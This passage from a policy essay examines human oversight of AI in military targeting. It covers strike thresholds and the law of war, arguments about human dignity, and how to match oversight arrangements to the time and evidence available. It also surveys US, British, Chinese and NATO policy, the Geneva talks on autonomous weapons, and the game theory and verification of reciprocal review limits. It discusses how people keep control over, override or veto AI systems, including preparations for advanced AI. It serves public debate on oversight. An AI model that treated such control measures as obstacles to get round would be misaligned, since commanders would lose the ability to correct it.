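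The threshold must also comply with the law of war, which requires attackers to presume that people are civilians in case of doubt. At a threshold of 70, 20 of the 36 vans struck are harmless, so this rule would almost certainly be unlawful, even if it led to the fewest deaths. A threshold of 90 is easier to defend because 10 of the 12 vans struck carry bombs, but it leads to 48 more deaths if each missed bomb kills 20 people. Deveraux's suggested limit on wheeled vehicles would prevent an autonomous weapon from attacking the van at all.

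Santoro also treats high stakes and little time as if they went together, which is only sometimes true. A crew has little time when a missile is approaching its ship, but a decision to bomb a headquarters in a crowded city also has very high stakes and may allow days for review. His argument is strong against relying on override when there are only seconds to decide, but much weaker against careful approval of a planned strike.

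### What advance rules miss

A fixed threshold can become harmful when the situation changes. Suppose the bombers switch to motorcycles, so that only 2 of the 1,000 vans carry bombs, each able to kill 20. A threshold of 70 would still lead to strikes on about 20 harmless vans. The expected death toll would be 88, compared with 40 if nobody struck any vans. Someone who monitored only the number of strikes would see it fall from 36 to about 22 in the month, which might look like success. Investigators would discover the problem only when they checked what the vans had contained.

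Santoro replies that if a situation is too new for a model trained on extensive data, a person under extreme pressure is unlikely to do better. This is fair if the person has the same information and has to choose whether to strike. But a person can also notice that something is odd and wait, send someone to look, or ask for help. Developers can and should give software the same options, but the software has to detect that a case is unfamiliar before it can refer the case to anyone.

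Ramos thinks the difficulty is permanent in ground combat. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and Ramos argues that software only compares patterns, whereas a soldier infers intent. The example is a good reason to keep autonomous weapons out of such places until somebody has tested them there. It doesn't prove that software could never learn to tell these cases apart, and soldiers get them wrong too.

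Proportionality is harder to settle with advance rules, because the acceptable harm depends on what the strike would achieve. Five expected civilian deaths could be excessive for killing one rifleman but not for destroying a launcher about to fire on a town. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American planners needed the defence secretary's approval for strikes expected to kill about 30 or more civilians. Such a threshold is useful for deciding who must review a strike, but it can't establish that a strike expected to kill 29 civilians is lawful.

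Responsible Statecraft adds that the law assumes an attacker can state the factual basis for believing that a target is military. If the target is a van, "it scored 93" is a poor answer by itself. "It scored 93, and ten of the last twelve vans that scored above 90 carried bombs" is better, but still gives no facts about that particular van. When there is time, someone should have to supply those facts.

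Another objection is that people restrain themselves less when they are further from the killing. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) calls AI a potential "moral car wash" that could let leaders experience violence as technically authorised rather than as their own act. *Crimes of Dispassion* points out that colonial wars and genocides used systematic methods of killing. These cases show that orderly procedures don't prevent atrocities, but it is harder to tell how much the procedures caused them, because the organisers often wanted to kill as many people as possible.

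Soldiers close to their targets also kill civilians, out of fear or revenge. If officials setting a threshold had to sign a document accepting two strikes a month on harmless vans, they might face what they are doing, or they might get used to the number. Requiring them to read the audit of each wrong strike, with the victims' names, would at least make it harder to think of the deaths as a statistic.

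### Whether a person should decide to kill

Some critics want a person to make the decision even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. Heyns (2017), a South African human rights lawyer, described being killed by an autonomous weapon as "death by algorithm". The argument from dignity is that taking a life is so serious that someone who understands what death means should decide it, and that a machine treats people as objects when it matches them to a pattern. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, are concerned that a machine takes over a role that has rested on human judgement, whether or not it decides as people do.

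Heller (2023), a professor of international law, objects that all these arguments idealise the human soldier. In a reply to critics, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) accepts that the errors of autonomous weapons may be unpredictable but asks, "Does that matter to a dead civilian?" If officers wrongly strike 40 of 1,000 targets and a machine would wrongly strike 20, insisting that officers decide means that people die in 20 extra strikes for the sake of a principle. Those people have a strong claim to the lower error rate, and it is hard to see how a human decision would have respected their dignity.

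Heller argues that a state that wants to use the weapon must show that the weapon complies with the law at least as well as soldiers would in that kind of combat. Heller thinks weapons could meet this standard fairly soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in cities, and accepts that some cases need human judgement, such as two boys playing with toy guns. Without published error rates to compare, the dilemma is still hypothetical for most targets.

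The dignity argument also does not prove that a person must approve each strike. An artillery crew firing at map coordinates never sees the people it kills, and an officer with 86 seconds per target hardly considers them as individuals. If dignity requires real thought about whether these people may be killed, a planner who spends a day deciding which unit a weapon may attack could meet that requirement better than the officer who approves each strike.

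Some of the conflict disappears if the person can veto strikes but not order them. Suppose the machine wrongly strikes 20 of 1,000 targets, and a reviewer stops 5 of those strikes along with 49 of the 980 valid ones. The veto can't add wrong strikes, unless developers or commanders become less careful because they expect the reviewer to catch mistakes. But the 49 surviving threats may kill soldiers or other civilians, who also have a claim to protection. Whether to have the veto therefore depends on the same weighing of errors as in the review formula. The dignity argument is a good reason to keep the veto when few people would die because of it, but the victims' claim seems stronger when many would.

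### Matching the arrangement to the decision

In *Human Oversight in AI-Driven Defence*, a paper for a NATO-linked centre, Scherrenburg proposes that people make final decisions on lethal force and that the threshold for handing other decisions to AI depend on their impact. The time available and the evidence about the system also matter when choosing an arrangement. A missile defence crew and a planner with a week to spare may both face deadly decisions, but the crew has much less time to make them.

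If people can undo a decision, monitoring and audits are usually enough. If they can't undo it but have time to review it, somebody should approve each case using independent evidence, with a second review where civilians are nearby. If they can't undo it and have no time to review it, they have to rely mostly on limits set in advance, which is acceptable only when tests in similar conditions support those limits. Without such tests, the default should be to hold fire or let people decide without the software's advice.

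*Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* (Annett, 2026) recommends moving authority between people and machines as the tempo, uncertainty and risk of escalation change. This is sensible in principle, since one campaign contains many kinds of decision. But the Patriot that destroyed the F-18 fired because an officer had forgotten, or did not know, which mode it was in. It would be safer to assign authority for each type of decision before the fighting starts, and to make any later change obvious to everyone involved.

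| Decision | Can people undo it? | Time available | Evidence about the system | Suitable arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting images for analysts | Mostly, by searching again | Hours or days | Cheap to collect | Monitoring and sampled audits |
| Choosing a campaign plan | Until the operation starts | Days | Weak, because experts disagree | Second review by separate staff, then the commander's approval |
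| Intercepting a missile aimed at a ship | No | Seconds | Good in trials, weaker near friendly aircraft | Limits in advance, and a monitor who can halt the system |
| Striking a launcher in open country | No | Minutes | Potentially good, if testers used similar targets | Limits in advance, approval of each strike, and audits |
| Bombing a building near homes | No | Often hours or days | Weak where records are old | Approval with a recent image, second review, and audits |
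| Striking a suspicious van in a city | No | Minutes | Poor | Approval with independent evidence, otherwise hold fire |
| Responding to a nuclear warning | No | Minutes | Almost none from real attacks | Human decision at every step, with direct access to separate sensors |

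## How states are preparing

Whichever arrangement a headquarters uses, it needs trained reviewers, test results and rules that officers have practised, and governments have to provide these in peacetime. Most official plans concern software that armed forces already use, but the United States has also ordered its military leaders to prepare for AI more capable than any that now exists.

### The American steering committee

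Section 1535 of the US defence act for 2026 required the defence secretary to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. Senator Mike Rounds had proposed it as the "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" (U.S. Senate, 2025). DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* uses IBM's definition of artificial general intelligence as a hypothetical stage at which AI can match or exceed people at any cognitive task. Such a system would by definition judge at least as well as the officers reviewing it.

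Under the U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), the deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead a committee that includes the deputy chiefs of the services. The committee must propose guardrails "to maintain, to the extent practical, appropriate human decision making". It must also assess how commanders would keep oversight when using advanced AI, and how people could override it.

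Much depends on what "practical" means. Read narrowly, it allows for cases such as a ship under missile attack, where nobody has time to approve each interception. Read broadly, it could let a headquarters that has cut its targeting staff to 20 people call it impractical to review 1,000 targets a day, even though the Pentagon itself created the shortage. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) rejects a similar excuse under the law of war, arguing that a force that chooses a fast, AI-based method cannot cite the resulting lack of time to justify skipping precautions. The committee could rule out the broad reading by judging practicality by the staff a commander could have had.

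Its study of overrides should also cover how often past overrides were right, for each kind of decision, and how quickly a headquarters could return to working without the system. This would be more useful than knowing only whether a commander can stop the machine. The Patriot crews that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 had that power, and a commander who overrules better software will sometimes make things worse.

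The committee has to meet at least every three months and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, with the unclassified part made public. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by 30 June that the Pentagon had created the committee or that it had met, and none seems to have appeared since. The Pentagon doesn't have to announce either step, so the lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that they haven't happened. But Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own, and even if it had started promptly, it would have had time for only three or four meetings before the report was due.

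Other signs are not encouraging. Senator Jim Banks asked for a briefing on the committee within 60 days (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026). Twelve days after that period ended, the Pentagon's AI chief gave a House subcommittee a long account of the department's plans. His *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) does not mention the committee, although the law makes him a member. Less than three months after the strike on the school in Minab, he told the subcommittee that the question about AI-enabled warfare was "not whether it works, but rather how it can be scaled".

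*Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting in October and commissioned a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and model control. The group's work might help with the technical side of overriding a model, but the report's topics don't obviously include how a commander should oversee one.

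The Pentagon is also short of people to oversee the AI it already has. The office responsible had filled three of its ten posts as of February 2026, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). That month, officials counted 378 uses of AI across the department, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. Other parts of the department share the oversight work, but the auditors also found that the forum for resolving such issues needed defined roles and a set meeting frequency.

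The steering committee expires at the end of 2027. An amendment filed in June (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would make preparing for artificial general intelligence a continuing duty of the Pentagon's AI chief. The amendment's outcome is unclear, but a continuing duty would suit the problem better than a temporary committee, since nobody knows when such systems will arrive.

### Autonomous Warfare Command

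On 30 September 2026, Defence Secretary Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the timetable in a memo of 30 November. The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command should begin limited operations by 1 October. A new combatant command needs legislation, but according to the memo, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress doesn't pass any.

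This project has two named leaders who report directly to Hegseth. The president should receive the nominee's name 24 days before the steering committee's report is due, so the Pentagon will choose who runs autonomous warfare before it has to explain how commanders should oversee more advanced AI. The approved mission is to build affordable unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers, and its published wording does not mention human judgement.

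The command could still improve oversight. The memo orders the services to create career fields for robotics, which could produce officers who know how these systems fail, something too few Patriot operators knew in 2003. One commander would also be easier to question than a dozen programme offices. In return for its approval, Congress could, for instance, require the commander to certify an error rate for each kind of target before a new weapon enters service.

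### Britain, Australia, China and NATO

Britain's rulebook, JSP 936, is broader and covers advisory software as well as weapons. It builds on five principles from the defence ministry's 2022 policy. One of these, "understanding", requires the relevant people to understand a system and its outputs well enough for their role. But the Strategic Defence Review of 2025 promised a "digital targeting web" by 2027 to connect sensors with weapons. According to Human Rights Watch, British forces tried out a prototype, Project ASGARD, in Estonia in 2025. Its promoters said it could cut targeting from hours or days to minutes and double the army's lethality. JSP 936 doesn't appear to set a minimum time or number of staff per target, so a British headquarters could follow it and still work too fast for anyone to check much.

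In a 2019 paper for the treaty talks in Geneva, Australia described its approach as a "system of control" that runs from a weapon's design through testing, training and mission orders to evaluation after use. This is a sensible approach to oversight, because each stage can catch different mistakes, but the paper was about weapons. For AI more generally, Australian defence scientists published *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* in 2021. It recommends that teams with riskier projects write a plan for meeting their legal and ethical duties, but it is a technical report and doesn't bind anyone. The five questions for legal officers in The Cove would probably be more useful in a classroom than either document, though they aren't official doctrine.

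China's public statements sound stricter than America's. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, it called for weapons to stay under human control and urged states not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. But in a 2018 paper, it had proposed restricting only autonomous weapons that could not be stopped once started, which would exclude a drone with an off switch. China said in its 2019 defence white paper that it expected "intelligent warfare", and in 2024 the South China Morning Post reported that researchers at a Chinese military college had built an AI "commander" for wargames, which they kept in the laboratory. China seems to have published nothing comparable to Directive 3000.09 or JSP 936, so outsiders can't tell what its officers have to check.

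NATO adopted an AI strategy in 2021 and revised it in 2024. One of its six principles, "governability", requires people to be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off. The alliance leaves most training and rules to its members. In 2025 it bought a version of Maven for its operational command, so officers from many countries may now review the same software's output under different national standards. JSP 936 would bind a British officer using the system, but the Pentagon's directive would not apply to an American doing the same work. The allies could agree on common minimum rules for the shared system far more easily than they could negotiate a treaty with Russia. These rules could specify what evidence a target file must contain and who keeps the log.

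Little is publicly known about how well any of these forces train their reviewers. Stanley reports that the Pentagon's generative AI platform had more than 1.2 million users in May 2026 and had delivered training to more than 30,000 people, or about one in 40. Many of the others may use it only for routine paperwork or may have learned elsewhere. Even so, the number of users is growing much faster than anyone could teach them to recognise a bad answer.

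### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The main international negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. It has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

A group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons had been working since 2024 on "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair later told a United Nations preparatory meeting. Campaigners criticised leading countries for stalling, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

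At the treaty's Review Conference in Geneva in November, a majority of the parties wanted to start negotiating a binding treaty, but the United States, Russia and others opposed this, the legal news site Jurist reports. The parties instead took a small step forward by giving the experts the task of drafting an instrument by the end of 2028. Only afterwards will they decide the question that divides them most, which is whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

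The United States prefers voluntary norms and wants the phrase "good faith human judgement and care" instead of "human control". Good faith depends on what a person sincerely believes rather than on what they can find out and stop. An officer who honestly trusts a target list and approves each entry in 20 seconds could therefore be acting in good faith with almost no control. The word "care" might rule this out, but it is as vague as "meaningful" in "meaningful human control".

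According to the Lieber Institute, American delegates also worry that too much emphasis on technical control could obscure commanders' duty to answer for what happens. This concern is reasonable, because a commander may never ask about a weapon's error rate even if the weapon can be stopped reliably. The article suggests combining the flexible American standard with minimum review procedures, systems that are easier to explain, and stricter requirements for the riskiest functions, which would bring the American position much closer to the one it opposes.

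Russia contends that existing law governs autonomous weapons. Jurist reports that most governments at the conference disagreed, because the laws of war were not written with automated targeting decisions in mind. Russia also raised procedural objections at the conference, and it had argued in an earlier working paper that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

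Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 civil society groups, has counted the supporters of a treaty in several ways:

- In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft (Stop Killer Robots (2025)).
- By August 2026, more than 70 states had said so (Stop Killer Robots (2026)).
- During the Review Conference, 98 states supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

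The growth from 42 states to more than 70 is a more reliable sign of momentum than the count of 98, since the first two numbers measure roughly the same commitment. The 98 come from a looser question about openness to talks, and a state that is open to talks may reject what they produce. The title of the Stop Killer Robots coalition's announcement, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, therefore overstates the result.

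The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Three days before the conference ended, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) had warned states to act now to preserve meaningful human control. Since 2021, the ICRC has called for bans on autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot adequately predict. It would allow other autonomous weapons under human supervision, with limits on their targets, area, duration and scale. Its legal argument is that attackers must be able to limit a weapon's effects, which they can't do without foreseeing them. Its ethical argument is that machines should not make life-and-death decisions about people. The specific limits are the strongest part of the proposal because a commander can check whether a patrol lasted two hours more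 easily than whether control was meaningful.

### Talks that include advisory software

Even a strict treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not cover most of the AI used in Iran and Gaza. People approved the targets that Maven and Lavender recommended, so neither counts as an autonomous weapon. Depending on its wording, the treaty could also encourage nominal human review. A state could take a banned autonomous drone, add an operator who has five seconds to press a button, and argue that the drone was no longer autonomous.

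The UN General Assembly has started a separate discussion of military AI as a whole, and states held informal exchanges on it in Geneva in June 2026. Human Rights Watch used the occasion to call for an immediate moratorium on any use of AI as the basis for targeting decisions, to last until states meet several conditions. One condition is that the speed and scale of operations stay within users' cognitive capacities, which would in effect limit how many targets each reviewer handles.

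That condition is good and addresses the problem with Lavender more directly than anything in the autonomous weapons talks. A moratorium covering every kind of target is harder to defend. If software identifies radars more accurately than analysts do, banning it could lead to more wrong strikes. The organisation also demands that states disclose how they use AI and how it affects civilians, which would help show where this is true.

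The REAIM summits on responsible AI in the military domain also cover advisory software. The Netherlands hosted the first in 2023, and both the United States and China endorsed its call to action. According to Reuters, 35 of the 85 countries at the third summit, held in Spain in February 2026, signed the final declaration, but the United States and China did not.

GC REAIM, a commission set up through this process, published *Responsible by Design* (2025). The commission mainly recommends that developers build legal and ethical compliance into a system from the start, and that armed forces do the same in their own institutions. It also considers future artificial general intelligence and calls for red lines on AI in nuclear decisions. Its advice is not binding on states. The commissioners included Payne, who ran the nuclear crisis games, and Horowitz, who helped to test the West Point cadets.

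Britain wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to secure a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed it on 30 November 2026, in a statement from his office calling on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, so the relevant countries would take part in the discussions. But it is unclear whether the compact would apply to armed forces, and the European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention both exclude national defence.

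| Effort | Does it cover advisory software? | Legal force | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva expert group | Largely not | Undecided | Drafting in 2027 and 2028 |
| UN exchanges on military AI | Yes | None | Held in June 2026 |
| REAIM summits | Yes | None | 35 states signed the 2026 declaration |
| Manchester Compact | Unclear | Undecided | British proposal for 2027 |

### Why states hesitate to slow down

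A state that reviews targets carefully may fear losing to a rival that doesn't, and the rival faces the same choice. The table gives invented values for how well a state does, where higher is better.

| | Rival reviews carefully | Rival reviews fast |
|---|---|---|
| State reviews carefully | 3 | 1 |
| State reviews fast | 4 | 2 |

Whatever its rival does, a state gets a higher payoff by reviewing fast. If the rival reviews slowly, the state gets 4 instead of 3, and if the rival reviews fast, it gets 2 instead of 1. The rival has the same incentive, so both review fast and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had reviewed slowly.

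Something similar happened with landmines in 2025, when Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. They cited the threat from Russia, which had never joined it.

American officials talk about AI in similar terms. In Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities* (2026), Senator Elissa Slotkin compared the competition with the nuclear race and put China 6 to 12 months behind. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told the same hearing that American troops would "pay the price in combat" without a dominant technological advantage. But a lead of that size leaves some time for testing. The 30 days needed for 3,000 test cases would use up between a sixth and a twelfth of it. Delaying every new model by 30 days would not make the loss grow, because each would arrive a month late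 and no later. (A lead in developing models may be larger or smaller than the lead in equipment that troops can use.)

The table also assumes that fast review wins wars, which is only sometimes true. Wrong strikes waste munitions, kill friendly pilots and alienate allies. If those losses reduced the 4 to 2.5, the best response to a careful rival would be to review carefully too. Each side would then review carefully if it were confident enough that the other would. Against fixed targets, where waiting a day does little harm, careful review might also be worth 2.5 against a fast rival, and a state would do best to review carefully whatever the rival did. The dilemma therefore arises mainly in missile defence and in strikes on launchers about to fire.

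The law requires a state to take feasible precautions to protect civilians even if its enemy takes none. An enemy's speed can affect what is feasible in a particular engagement, but it doesn't permit the state to lower its standards across all engagements.

### Verification and reciprocal limits

Where the dilemma is real, states could agree to keep careful review and check on each other. Suppose a state with the values in the first table cheats on such an agreement. It gets 4 if nobody notices, but only 2 if the rival finds out and starts reviewing fast as well. With a chance d of discovery, cheating pays unless

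4(1 − d) + 2d < 3

so the chance of discovery has to exceed 50%. If secretly skipping review could decide a war in its first week and was worth 10, the chance would have to exceed 87.5%.

Reliably detecting whether a weapon needs human approval seems out of reach. Inspectors could count missile silos from satellites, but a drone that needs human approval can look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update can remove the requirement overnight. The March letter from the Office of Senator Jim Banks about the steering committee lists power use, cooling, chip flows and facility layout as possible signs of secret AI development. These signs could reveal a large data centre, but not how long an officer spent on a target file.

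Logs might help investigators after an incident. A state could publish a short digital fingerprint of each day's encrypted targeting records without revealing what they contain. If investigators later got access to the records, they could confirm that nobody had altered them since the fingerprint was published. This would not prove that the logs were complete or that reviewers had thought about what they approved. States would also hesitate to open records that an enemy could use to learn how to fool their software.

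Rules are easier to enforce when each side can see whether the other is following them. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on how their warships and aircraft should behave near each other at sea. The agreement needed no inspectors, because each navy could see what the other did, and it lasted through the rest of the Cold War. The ban on biological weapons, which opened for signature the same year, also had no system of inspection, and the Soviet Union violated it by secretly running a huge weapons programme. A state could see whether a rival's armed autonomous drones were keeping an agreed distance from its ships, but it would struggle to tell whether the rival was keeping a promise to spend ten minutes reviewing each target.

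Some measures are worth adopting even if a rival cheats. In a letter in May, Banks (2026) asked which AI policies the United States would want for its own security and should discuss with China even if it knew China would break them. Testing models before use probably qualifies, as does giving officers who assess nuclear warnings direct access to separate sensors. A hotline for reporting that a drone has attacked without orders would also help. Each side would have its own reasons to use it honestly, since reporting a real accident might prevent a retaliatory strike and faking one would be risky.
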